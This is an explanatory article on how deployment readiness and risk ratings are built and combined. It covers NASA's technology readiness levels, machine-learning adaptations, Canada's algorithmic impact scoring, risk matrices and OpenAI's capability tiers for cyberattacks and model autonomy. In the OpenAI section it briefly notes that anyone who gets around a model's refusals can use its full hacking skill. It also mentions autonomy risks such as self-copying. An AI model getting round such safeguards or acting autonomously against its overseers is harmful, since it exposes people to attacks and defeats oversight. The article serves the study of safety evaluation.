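# Readiness and risk ratings for AI deployment: how they are built, whether raters agree, and what happens when teams rate themselves

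## What is a readiness rating, and what decision does it serve?

A readiness rating is a graded judgement of whether a system is fit for a stated use. A rater compares the system with written criteria and assigns a level from 1 to 9, a tier such as High or Critical, or a phrase such as "very low risk". The practice began with spacecraft and spread to weapons procurement and heavy industry. Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use similar ratings when they decide what to release.

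A company might build an AI agent to find and repair security holes in its customers' servers. The team then has to recommend releasing the agent to everyone, releasing it with restrictions (for example, only to vetted customers), or waiting. The recommendation is based on several hundred pages of test results, but the executive who decides will read only a one-line summary that includes the rating.

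### The parts of a rating scheme

A readiness rating scheme has six parts. The object is the system together with the use its owner intends for it. The bands are the steps of the scale, and each has at least one criterion, a written condition that a system must meet to enter the band. A rater weighs evidence, such as test reports or trial logs, to decide whether the system meets the criterion. Each band also has an action, which may be to ship the system, restrict it, wait, or test again.

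The definition of the object being rated should include its configuration and environment. NASA rates hardware from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for hardware proven in a real mission. According to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), a unit earns a 9 under NASA's rules only for the configuration and environment in which it has already operated. The identical unit goes back to 5 in a different configuration. By the same logic, a rating that the security agent earned on its maker's own servers would not cover its use on a hospital's.

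The criteria for a level can also differ from the evidence required to show that a team has met them. The National Research Council's *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008) includes a table of NASA's readiness levels, with one column for each level's definition and another for its "exit criteria". The top level is defined as a successful mission, but its exit criterion calls for documentation of that mission. A team could honestly believe that it had met the definition without having the required documentation.

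The fullest official guidance on who should do the rating comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) provides for an independent team when a decision commits large sums, and for self-ratings by project staff when the purpose is day-to-day management. When the guide was published, US law barred a major weapons programme from passing "Milestone B", its official start, until a senior official had certified that its technology had worked in a relevant environment. The certification had to be based on an independent review.

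### Four things that ratings measure

Ratings measure at least four different things, and the words for their bands overlap. Maturity is how far a system has come from idea to proven use, so higher is better. Dangerous capability is how much harm the system could do, or help someone do, without safeguards, so higher is worse. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the rater accounts for safeguards, so higher is also worse. Strength of evidence is how much testing supports the other ratings and how good that testing was.

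The invented security agent could score differently on all four at once.

| Quantity | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | 8 of 9 | The finished product has passed every acceptance test on copies of customers' servers. |
| Dangerous capability | High | An agent that finds holes in order to repair them can also find them for an attacker. |
| Residual risk | Low | Only vetted customers get access, and a person approves each change before it takes effect. |
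| Strength of evidence | Weak | The team tested those safeguards for two days, and no outsider tried to get round them. |

These ratings can differ without contradicting one another because they measure different things. If the company stops vetting its customers, residual risk rises but dangerous capability stays the same. If it pays outsiders to attack the safeguards for a month, the evidence gets stronger, whether or not the risk rating changes. Reducing the table to a single rating hides these differences. "High" could mean that the agent is mature or that it is dangerously capable, and "Low" could reassure an executive who doesn't know how little testing was done.

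Real schemes are open to the same confusion. NASA's scale measures maturity, yet managers would like to use it to gauge risk, and GAO warns that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) explain in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* that a level records what engineers have already achieved. A technology at level 6 may therefore still face longer and costlier development than one at level 2. Risk also combines the probability of trouble with its consequences, and a maturity level bears at most on the probability. They accept a weak link between maturity and risk, because fewer steps remain on which something can go wrong as a technology moves up the scale.

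### NASA's technology readiness levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Space programmes were growing more complex, as Salazar and Russi-Vigoya (2021) recount in *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level*, and the agency wanted a simple figure for the maturity of the technologies a mission depended on. Sadin's scale had seven levels, which Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen first formally defined in a 1989 paper. Part of the motive was that researchers and mission planners disagreed about when a technology had been shown to be ready.

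NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) was the first publication to describe each level in detail, and it also gave the rough cost of reaching each one. From 2001 the US Department of Defense required the levels in all its new procurement programmes. Oil companies, aircraft makers and the European Union's research funders also adopted them.

| Level | What has happened | Mankins on the cost of reaching it |
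|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported basic principles. | Very low |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, still speculative. | Very low |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments support the concept. | Low |
| 4 | The basic components work together in a laboratory. | Low to moderate, probably several times level 3 |
| 5 | The components work together in a relevant environment. | Moderate, likely several times level 4 |
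| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment. | A fraction of level 7 on the ground, nearly the same in space |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in space. | A significant fraction of level 8 |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its flight qualification. | Typically the highest of all |
| 9 | The finished system has worked in a real mission. | Less than level 8 |

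A study of how the strength of a new fibre changes with temperature is enough for level 1. Level 6 requires a working model in a "relevant environment", which GAO defines as a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation. Some technologies have to be tested in the real environment. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works, so engineers have to fly a scale model in space to reach level 6. Level 9 requires successful operation in an actual mission, including the small repairs that follow a launch.

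A top rating does not carry over to a new version of a technology. In NASA's example, an engineer's idea for a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells would start at level 1, while the existing design kept its 9. This is awkward for AI, because a developer may retrain a model every few months and sell it under the same name. The scale also suits software in general less well than hardware. Experts consulted by GAO pointed out that software that isn't part of a device has no physical properties to observe, and they wanted better descriptions of the evidence needed to prove each level. Several groups have nonetheless adapted the levels to AI.

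### Ordinal scales, and why the steps are unequal

NASA's levels form an ordinal scale, meaning the steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens described such scales in 1946 in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, and gave the hardness of minerals as a classic example. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, but the ranking doesn't show how much harder each is than the next. The numerals on an ordinal scale are labels, so the letters A to I would work just as well for NASA's nine levels.

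Whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9 therefore depends on what one measures. Edmund Conrow, an engineer, asked experts to compare the levels in pairs for maturity and fitted a curve to their answers, which El-Khoury and Kenley reproduce:

adjusted value = 0.346 + 0.012 × level³

On this curve the step from level 3 to level 4 is worth 0.44 and the step from 8 to 9 is worth 2.60, nearly six times as much. Yet in the records of 19 NASA aeronautics technologies that El-Khoury and Kenley analyse, both steps took a median of one year, though only 12 of the 19 had made the last step and one of those took 11 years over it. Mankins expected level 9 to cost less to reach than level 8. No single spacing of the levels fits maturity, time and cost. El-Khoury and Kenley are sceptical of the experts' curve because it is not clear what an expert means by calling level 9 two and a half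 times as mature as level 6.

Averages of readiness levels can mislead because the steps between levels are unequal. Suppose one system has three components at levels 3, 5 and 9, and another has three components at level 6. The averages are 5.7 and 6, so the second system looks readier. With the calibrated values from Conrow's curve, the averages become 3.9 and 2.9, which reverses the order. Medians avoid this problem because level 5 ranks below level 6 on any spacing that keeps the levels in order. Stevens therefore accepted medians for ordinal scales and, strictly speaking, ruled out means. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, put the average deviation between the numbers one to nine and the calibrated values at 166%.

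Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than some of his followers. He conceded that it often leads to fruitful results, and thought banning it would probably serve no good purpose. Almost fifty years later, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson objected to the whole classification, partly because its users ignored decades of progress in data analysis. The dispute matters to anyone who averages forty ratings, but not to an executive who reads only one.

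### The case for ratings and the case against

Supporters of ratings start with the need to compare technologies. Mankins wanted a consistent way to compare the maturity of quite different ones, and the lack of a common standard can cause problems. In 2010, for example, GAO found that the US Department of Energy could not properly inform policymakers about the progress of two technologies for cutting carbon emissions from coal plants, because it had no standard benchmarks for their maturity.

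Ratings also leave a record. GAO wants the report behind each rating to contain the supporting evidence and management's written response, including any dissent, so that an auditor can later check who believed what. In 2008, when the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme was halfway through its schedule and had spent $12 billion, GAO's auditors could report that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was cancelled three years later.

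The trigger is the rule that sets which band permits which action. An organisation that fixes it in advance has less room to bargain when the deadline arrives, and GAO's experts saw the assessments as protection for managers who might be coerced into accepting immature technology. A study of 62 American defence programmes, cited by Olechowski and colleagues, gives some support for waiting for a high level. Programmes whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while the rest averaged 32% growth in development cost and a delay of 20 months.

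That is a correlation, and programmes that start with immature technology may simply be more ambitious. Olechowski and colleagues also mention research that found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's later performance. So a technology's maturity may predict trouble even if rating it does little to prevent that trouble. The defence figures also apply only loosely to a company about to release an AI agent, because the outcomes in the 62 programmes were money and time, while the company has to worry about harm to the people who use the agent or meet it.

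Critics' first objection to ratings is that they hide detail. An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, the safety device that seals an oil well, with new valves that nobody had yet tested under the sea. The valves were at level 3, so the whole preventer was rated level 3, which alarmed management. A session in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to level 5 quickly and easily, but the summary showed the same number as it would have for a problem that needed years to fix.

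The other complaint is false precision. A single digit looks like a measurement, but it rests on words such as "demonstration" and "relevant environment", which different professions understand differently, and raters may disagree about which band applies. A rating also goes out of date, after one to six months according to GAO's experts. NASA's scale is the most widely adopted readiness scale, but *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* points to evidence that nobody has thoroughly validated it. Olechowski and colleagues doubt that one number can usefully describe a complex system, and would rather show a manager the ratings of all the components together in a chart that follows the system's design.

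## How are criteria written and combined into one rating?

NASA's readiness levels suit a device that engineers design, test in increasingly harsh settings, and then fly. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, so it can pass every laboratory test and still fail when the data change. Groups that adapt the levels to AI therefore have to decide what each criterion should require and how to combine findings about the model, its data and the people around it into one rating.

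### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps NASA's system of numbered readiness levels but rewrites the criteria. Its Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) run from 0 to 9, and a project goes through a review before leaving each level.

| Level | What the team does | Who reviews, or what the review covers |
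|---|---|---|
| 0 First principles | Works out an idea and its mathematics, often without data | The head of the research team, alone |
| 1 Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample data | Fellow researchers, for scientific rigour |
| 2 Proof of principle | Tests in simulated settings and writes formal requirements | Whether reproducible results support the earlier claims |
| 3 System development | Turns research code into a prototype | Engineers and applied AI staff join the panel |
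| 4 Proof of concept | Demonstrates the technology in a real scenario, on real data | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5 Capability | Hands the work from researchers to a mixed group | Whether the checks planned at level 2 are complete |
| 6 Application development | Writes product-quality code | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7 Integration | Builds the technology into existing production systems | Data pipelines and test suites |
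| 8 Mission-ready | Shows that the final form works under expected conditions | All stakeholders, on every requirement |
| 9 Deployment | Monitors and maintains the live system | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

At a review, the team presents its work alongside the written requirements and the check for each one. The reviewers either move the project up or list the remaining tasks, quantified where possible. They also go through the organisation's ethics checklist at every review, because the panel changes as the project moves up. At level 0, the head of the lab alone decides whether an idea is sound, while at level 8 everyone with a stake in the product helps decide whether to ship it.

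Lavin and colleagues want level 5 to be hard to pass, because from there on the organisation commits money to a product. They think most of the industry skips levels 5 to 7, since a typical team takes a ready-made model, tunes it on its own data and deploys it. MLTRL lets a project start at a later level, because few companies do basic research, but the project cannot skip any level after that. The company in the invented security agent example could buy a language model and start at level 3, but it would still have to go through every later review.

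Each project also has a summary card, which grows as the project moves up. In the preprint of their paper, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) include a sample card for level 4 software that helps specialists examine brain tissue. The card lists the owners, the reviewers, the data set versions and an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. It also lists the conditions on that figure: the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, a new imaging source means retraining the whole model, and nobody has validated the software for other diseases. These conditions would be more useful to a hospital with a different scanner than the level itself.

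Projects in MLTRL also move down levels on purpose, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". Some switchbacks follow a technical surprise. For example, if an image-recognition algorithm turns out to work only with a class of camera that the product won't have, it drops from level 6 to level 3 and has to be tested again on the product's lower-grade camera. Reviewers can also send a component back, often for business reasons such as a change in funding. Other switchbacks are planned from the start, one from level 4 to level 2 and another from level 9 to level 4.

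A switchback lowers a component's rating, and the component must then pass the reviews again. Any change to a component of a deployed system must also go back through level 7 or an earlier level, so a retrained model can't keep its predecessor's rating of 9 just because it has the same name. But a developer that updates its model every week would have to hold at least two reviews a week if it followed this rule literally.

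Lavin and colleagues compare MLTRL to a pilot's checklist and warn against treating it as an autopilot. Their evidence for it comes from projects in which they or their organisations took part. One project uses software to find meteors in footage from hundreds of cameras. Before deployment, the team moved a promising training method back from level 8 to level 7 so that the rest of the system could go ahead without it. Lavin and colleagues often say that a team would have missed a problem without MLTRL, but they don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use it.

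### Five dimensions that can hold back a mature system

An MLTRL level still mainly measures how far a project has progressed. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this is not enough for military AI. A system could reach NASA's level 7, with a prototype working in its operational environment, and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would keep the staged levels and add five dimensions, each with a minimum standard for deployment.

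The first is alignment, which here means that the system stays within its commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. For example, an armed drone circling in search of targets must respect a ceasefire. Justified confidence means that test evidence, including stress tests, supports the trust people place in the system. Governance covers who answers for the system, who monitors it after release and whether anyone can switch it off. Data readiness means that the training and test data cover the conditions the system will meet. Human readiness means that operators know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it.

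A low rating on one dimension does not always block deployment. Commanders with an urgent need may field a system that only partly meets one standard, provided they know about the gap and plan around it. Browne and Bailey think other shortfalls, such as a low rating for alignment or confidence, should stop the project until the team fixes them. They give no rule for deciding which shortfalls should stop a project, so how strictly the framework limits deployment depends on who may grant a waiver.

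The paper has no case results from real systems. Its examples are illustrations, such as a vision system that learned mostly from daytime images and so gets a low data rating for night operations. Its forerunner, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), comes closest to a trial. It applied the five dimensions to hypothetical systems and found that those with high technology readiness levels often fell short on the AI-specific ratings. Because the systems were hypothetical, this only illustrates how the two kinds of rating can differ, and how often they do so in practice is unknown.

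### Observable evidence and judgement

Browne and Bailey ask what would count as "aligned" enough, and concede that the answer is partly a value judgement. Their suggestions for governance are easier to check, because a rater can find out whether an independent test organisation has certified the system or whether the project carried out a safety board's recommendations.

Wherever people write criteria, some leave more to the rater's judgment than others. One criterion for the security agent might be that it ran for thirty days on the live servers of twenty pilot customers, which a stranger could confirm from the logs. Another might be that the agent is "adequately robust". The rater then has to decide what it should be robust against and how much is enough, and two raters could reach opposite conclusions from the same logs.

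A team can meet an observable criterion without achieving its purpose. For example, thirty days without incident on twenty well-maintained servers are weak evidence of how a system will behave on a neglected one. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that an organisation can have all the right formal processes and merely be ticking boxes. A list of required events also cannot cover a danger that its writer did not foresee, whereas a broader criterion such as "adequately robust" allows a rater who notices the danger to object.

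One compromise is to turn the judgement into a numerical threshold beforehand. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of release tests for important groups of users, such as requiring that a group's error rate stay below 5% and change by less than 1% from the previous model. Somebody still has to choose the 5%, but they do it once and in writing, before anyone knows which release it will block. *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence* (Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum, 2025) takes a similar approach to values that are harder to measure, with four Ethics Readiness Levels that turn ethical principles into concrete prompts, checks and controls for system designers.

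An interview that Breck and colleagues held at Google suggests that wording can matter a lot. They asked a speech team whether it had considered inclusiveness. The team confidently answered that its system could not be biased, since it only received "vectors of numbers". The interviewers then asked whether the team had checked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, and whether it had hired a diverse group of people to score the results. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had missed something and said it would look into it. This is a single anecdote, but the first question seems to have failed because the team could answer it with an opinion of its own system instead of saying what it had done.

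### The minimum rule

Google's ML Test Score combines the results of individual tests into one rating in two steps. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. One test is whether the team can quickly and safely return to an earlier version of the model. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each area's score is the sum of its points, up to seven, and the final score is the lowest of the four area scores.

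The score then falls into one of six bands. Zero means "more of a research project than a productionized system", a score above 2 and up to 3 means reasonably tested, and anything above 5 is exceptional. Suppose a system scores 6 for data, 5 for the model, 4 for infrastructure and 1.5 for monitoring. Its final score is 1.5, the lowest of the four, so perfecting the data tests would not raise it. One more automated monitoring test would raise it to 2.5 and into the next band. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they wanted teams to attend to all four areas. The drawback they saw is that an engineer's hard work may leave the score unchanged, and they did not know how that would affect people's willingness to use the scoring system.

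The minimum protects only against a weak area, because points within each area are added together. Breck and colleagues single out one monitoring test as perhaps the most important and the least used. It checks whether the code that computes an input during training gives the same value as the code that computes it in live use. Such mismatches had caused failures for many Google teams. A system without this test that passed the other 27 automatically would score 6 for monitoring and 7 in every other area, so it would still be in the top band.

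Breck and colleagues discussed the tests with 36 Google teams in structured interviews. No test was in use at more than 80% of the teams, although for most tests at least half of the teams had made a start. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another, which ran a global service, realised that it would not notice if predictions went wrong in a single country. Several assumed that a larger team, whose system fed theirs or delivered their results, would catch any problem.

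Convenience strongly influenced which tests teams adopted. Many first tried new models on a small share of live traffic, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software did it once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do it again.

Breck and colleagues set the bands by comparing scores with people's general impressions of Google's systems. They do not report whether systems with higher scores failed less often, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to release a system. They also wrote the tests mainly for models that learn continuously from labelled data. The tests fit less well when a company builds an agent on another firm's language model and may never see the training data.

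MLTRL also has a minimum rule, so a system takes the level of its least mature part. For example, suppose a rater scores the security agent from 1 to 9 on Browne and Bailey's five dimensions. It gets 9 for alignment, 8 for justified confidence, 8 for governance and 7 for data, but it gets 2 for human readiness because nobody has trained the customers' staff who must approve each repair.

| Rule | Result | What the result leaves out |
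|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8 | That one dimension is at 2 |
| Median | 8 | Everything about the lowest rating, which could be 1 or 7 |
| Minimum | 2 | The four high ratings, and how hard the low one is to fix |
| At least 5 on every dimension | Fail | How many dimensions fell short, and by how much |

An executive who sees an average of 6.8 would probably think the agent is nearly ready. But a system with no serious weakness, rated 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, would get the same average. The average also assumes equal steps between bands, which an ordinal scale does not have. The minimum of 2 avoids that assumption, but it doesn't show whether the agent is weak on one criterion or on all of them, and a week of training might fix the problem behind this agent's 2. BP's managers had the same difficulty with their blowout preventer, which was rated 3 overall because its valves were untested.

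The choice between the rules depends on whether strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. Here it can't, because the plan relies on a person to catch the agent's mistakes, and good training data don't help if that person approves every repair unread. A minimum suits cases like this, where every dimension is necessary. It is too harsh where one safeguard can replace another, such as when automatic backups would undo a bad repair. Using the minimum also assumes that a 2 for human readiness is as bad as a 2 for data, and whoever writes the criteria has to make that true.

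The minimum rule also turns small rating errors into low overall ratings. Suppose a system deserves a 7 on all five dimensions, and each rating independently has a 20% chance of being one band too low. The chance that the minimum falls below 7 is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten dimensions, it is 89%. A scheme with many dimensions will therefore tend to give low ratings, whatever the quality of the systems. A team under pressure can also see exactly which rating it needs to dispute.

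Some recent schemes mix the methods. Guinard (2026), in *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)*, rates the written instructions that companies give to language models. He pairs a nine-level scale with a score over several dimensions, and adds thresholds so that a high total cannot cover for a weak link. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* has a simpler sum:

readiness = reversibility + stewardship + (1 − criticality)

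Each term runs from 0 to 1, so the total runs from 0 to 3. A low-stakes project that is easy to reverse would score 2 even with no stewardship. The school uses override rules in addition to the sum.

### Point scoring

Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit, must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This questionnaire uses points to place a system in one of four impact levels. The score reflects how much harm the system could do and how well the department manages that risk, with higher scores being worse. Higher levels require more safeguards, including stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

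In the version of May 2026, 65 questions about risk produce a raw score of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to manage the risks, produce up to 77 points. The two combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score equals the raw score less 15% of itself.

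The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

A system with a raw score of 98 out of 169, or 58%, is at Level III, "high impact", without the deduction. The deduction lowers its score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". The same drop in level applies to any raw score between 51% and about 58.8%, roughly a third of the Level III band. Because the deduction is a percentage, it removes more points from higher scores. Raw scores from 76% to about 88%, half of the top band, fall from Level IV to Level III.

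The deduction is also all or nothing. The 80% threshold is 61.6 points, so a department with 61 points for mitigation gets no more credit than one with none. One more point would move the example system down a level, and the department would need fewer safeguards. The department answers the questions itself, although it must be ready to produce documents on request. A department near the threshold therefore has a reason to interpret the mitigation questions in its own favour.

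A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions a missing answer makes the system look safer. The department must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when many answers are likely to be unknown, and again before the system goes into use, when it can update those answers if it has the missing information by then.

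Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a very high score in another. The impact questions, which cover rights, health, livelihoods and how easily people can reverse a decision, carry 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them and no points elsewhere would score 31% and be rated Level II. Such a system may not exist, but it would be rated Level IV if the overall rating were the highest rating on any dimension, which is the risk equivalent of the minimum rule.

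Not every system receives the deduction. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system for managing a claims workload, which had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It did not receive the deduction, so its score stayed at 30. This still placed it at Level I, where it needed no peer review or public notice.

Scores from different years are hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had the same 15% rule but a maximum raw score of 126, so 70 points was 56% of the maximum then and is 41% now. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that such scores can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread them, especially if the tool comes with too little guidance.

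### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood of an event on one side and its severity on the other. The designer labels each cell low, medium or high in advance, and a rater only has to find the right row and column. Hospitals, water suppliers and road builders use such grids. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

His simplest case has two rows and two columns. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5, and the true risk is one multiplied by the other. An event that is low on both counts gets the label "low", an event that is high on only one gets "medium", and an event that is high on both gets "high". Now compare two events:

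- Likelihood 0.49 and severity 0.49 give a risk of 0.24, in the low cell.
- Likelihood 0.51 and severity 0.10 give a risk of 0.05, in a medium cell.

The matrix ranks the second event higher, although its risk is only about a fifth as large. Moving the cutoff would not fix this. A rise in likelihood can offset a fall in severity, so events of equal risk lie along a curve, which the straight edges of the cells cannot match.

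How often the matrix misorders risks depends on how likelihood and severity are related. If they are independent and every value is equally likely, the two-by-two grid puts about 17% of pairs of one low and one medium event in the wrong order (the exact share is ¼ × ln 2). That may be tolerable for a rough tool. The matrix does much worse when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's example, in which likelihood and severity always add up to the same total. Suppose that total is 0.75. An event with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low, while one with likelihood 0.15 and severity 0.60 has a risk of 0.09 and is rated medium. With this total, every low event has a risk of at least 0.125 and every medium event has less, so the matrix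 gets every such comparison wrong, whereas random guessing would get half of them right.

The blog Eight to Late (2009), which works through the proof, accepts that this pattern is a practical worry. The worry seems natural for AI products too, since an assistant may make small mistakes every day and a disastrous one very rarely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Cox also objected that grids are coarse, estimating that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

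Defenders of the matrix concede much of this. Talbot (2018) grants that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but values the grid as a quick way to produce and present workshop results. He also criticizes Cox's examples, saying that the only consequence table in Cox's article is poorly defined and that the article gives groups of probabilities instead of proper descriptions of likelihood. Better wording would help raters choose the right cell, but the arithmetic above applies even when they choose correctly. Cox acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together.

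Vatanpour and colleagues offer a stronger defence, based on data. They built a matrix for twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. Even so, every infection in the medium band had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the low band. The researchers produced a reversal only by generating artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. However, risks within the low band differed by a factor of 1,000.

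Their choice of scale may explain part of this good result. Each step on their grid stood for roughly a tenfold change in frequency or severity. On such a scale, events of equal risk lie along a straight diagonal. A grid with many cells can follow that diagonal fairly closely, unlike a grid with only two columns split at the midpoint.

A team that has real probabilities could multiply them by values instead of using a grid. In MLTRL, for example, each requirement's risk can be calculated as its probability of failure times a value from 1 to 10. This removes the boundaries between cells, but the short value scale can still give very different risks the same score. If the security agent has a one-in-ten chance of sending a report late, with a value of 1, the risk is 0.1. A one-in-a-hundred chance of wiping a customer's database, with a value of 10, is also 0.1, though few customers would regard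 the two as equal. Vatanpour and colleagues would not abandon matrices entirely, but they want the results to inform decisions, not drive them.

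## How do AI companies use capability tiers to decide on release?

Several large AI developers publish policies that sort their models into bands by dangerous capability and set an action for each band. A capability threshold defines each band by describing an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the oldest such policies, and OpenAI has published two versions of it and a companion document. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that it had placed in the framework's highest band.

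### The 2023 version

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December of that year. It covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people). Each area had four bands, each with its own criterion. The criteria for cyberattacks refer to exploits, which are working methods of attack through a flaw in software, and zero-day exploits, which use a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

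| Band | What the model can do in a cyberattack |
|---|---|
| Low | Help only with tasks other than programming, such as translation |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time a key task takes |
| High | Work out "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
| Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal |

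OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was High or below. A rating above the limit in any one risk area was enough to block that step. This works like the minimum rule, but uses the highest rating instead of the lowest because higher is worse on this scale.

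Under this version, the rating determined whether a model could be released, at least on paper. The hypothetical security agent would probably be rated High without safeguards. Its maker would have to add safeguards, rerun the same tests and get a Medium rating before release. OpenAI allowed some flexibility by counting restricting a model to trusted customers as a possible safeguard.

### The 2025 version

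In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI kept the High and Critical capability tiers but dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no part in its work. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route without precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

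For cyberattacks, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is rated Critical if it can find and build, without human help, zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise a novel attack given only a general goal. Only the second Critical criterion is unchanged from 2023.

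OpenAI also stopped giving models a second rating with safeguards on. It called the old method of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of hacking skill, but anyone who gets around the refusals can use the model's full skill.

OpenAI replaced the two ratings with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI may release a model that reaches the High threshold once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what would meet a Critical standard.

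The rating now measures only dangerous capability. The company judges residual risk separately and doesn't sort it into bands. The security agent would still be rated High, and its release would depend on how the company interprets the word "sufficiently".

OpenAI gave examples of safeguards and of ways to test them, but did not specify what results would count as passing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard very vague and said it was unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI gave no examples for Critical models, explaining in 2025 that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

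### The three tiers of 2026

OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three numbered tiers. For "cyber offense" they are:

- Tier 1: the model gives help no better than public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods.
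- Tier 2: the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. The rest closely follows the High criterion.
- Tier 3: the Critical criterion, almost word for word.

The new tiers again describe a level below High. They also use a much lower threshold for harm, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. As a result, the same description of a model's hacking ability now serves as the warning sign for two very different sizes of disaster.

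OpenAI applies the same rule to every tier instead of assigning each tier its own action. It won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. It must write down why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An outsider could probably learn more from that document than from the tier number.

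### Who proposes, reviews and approves a rating

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI's safety leaders.

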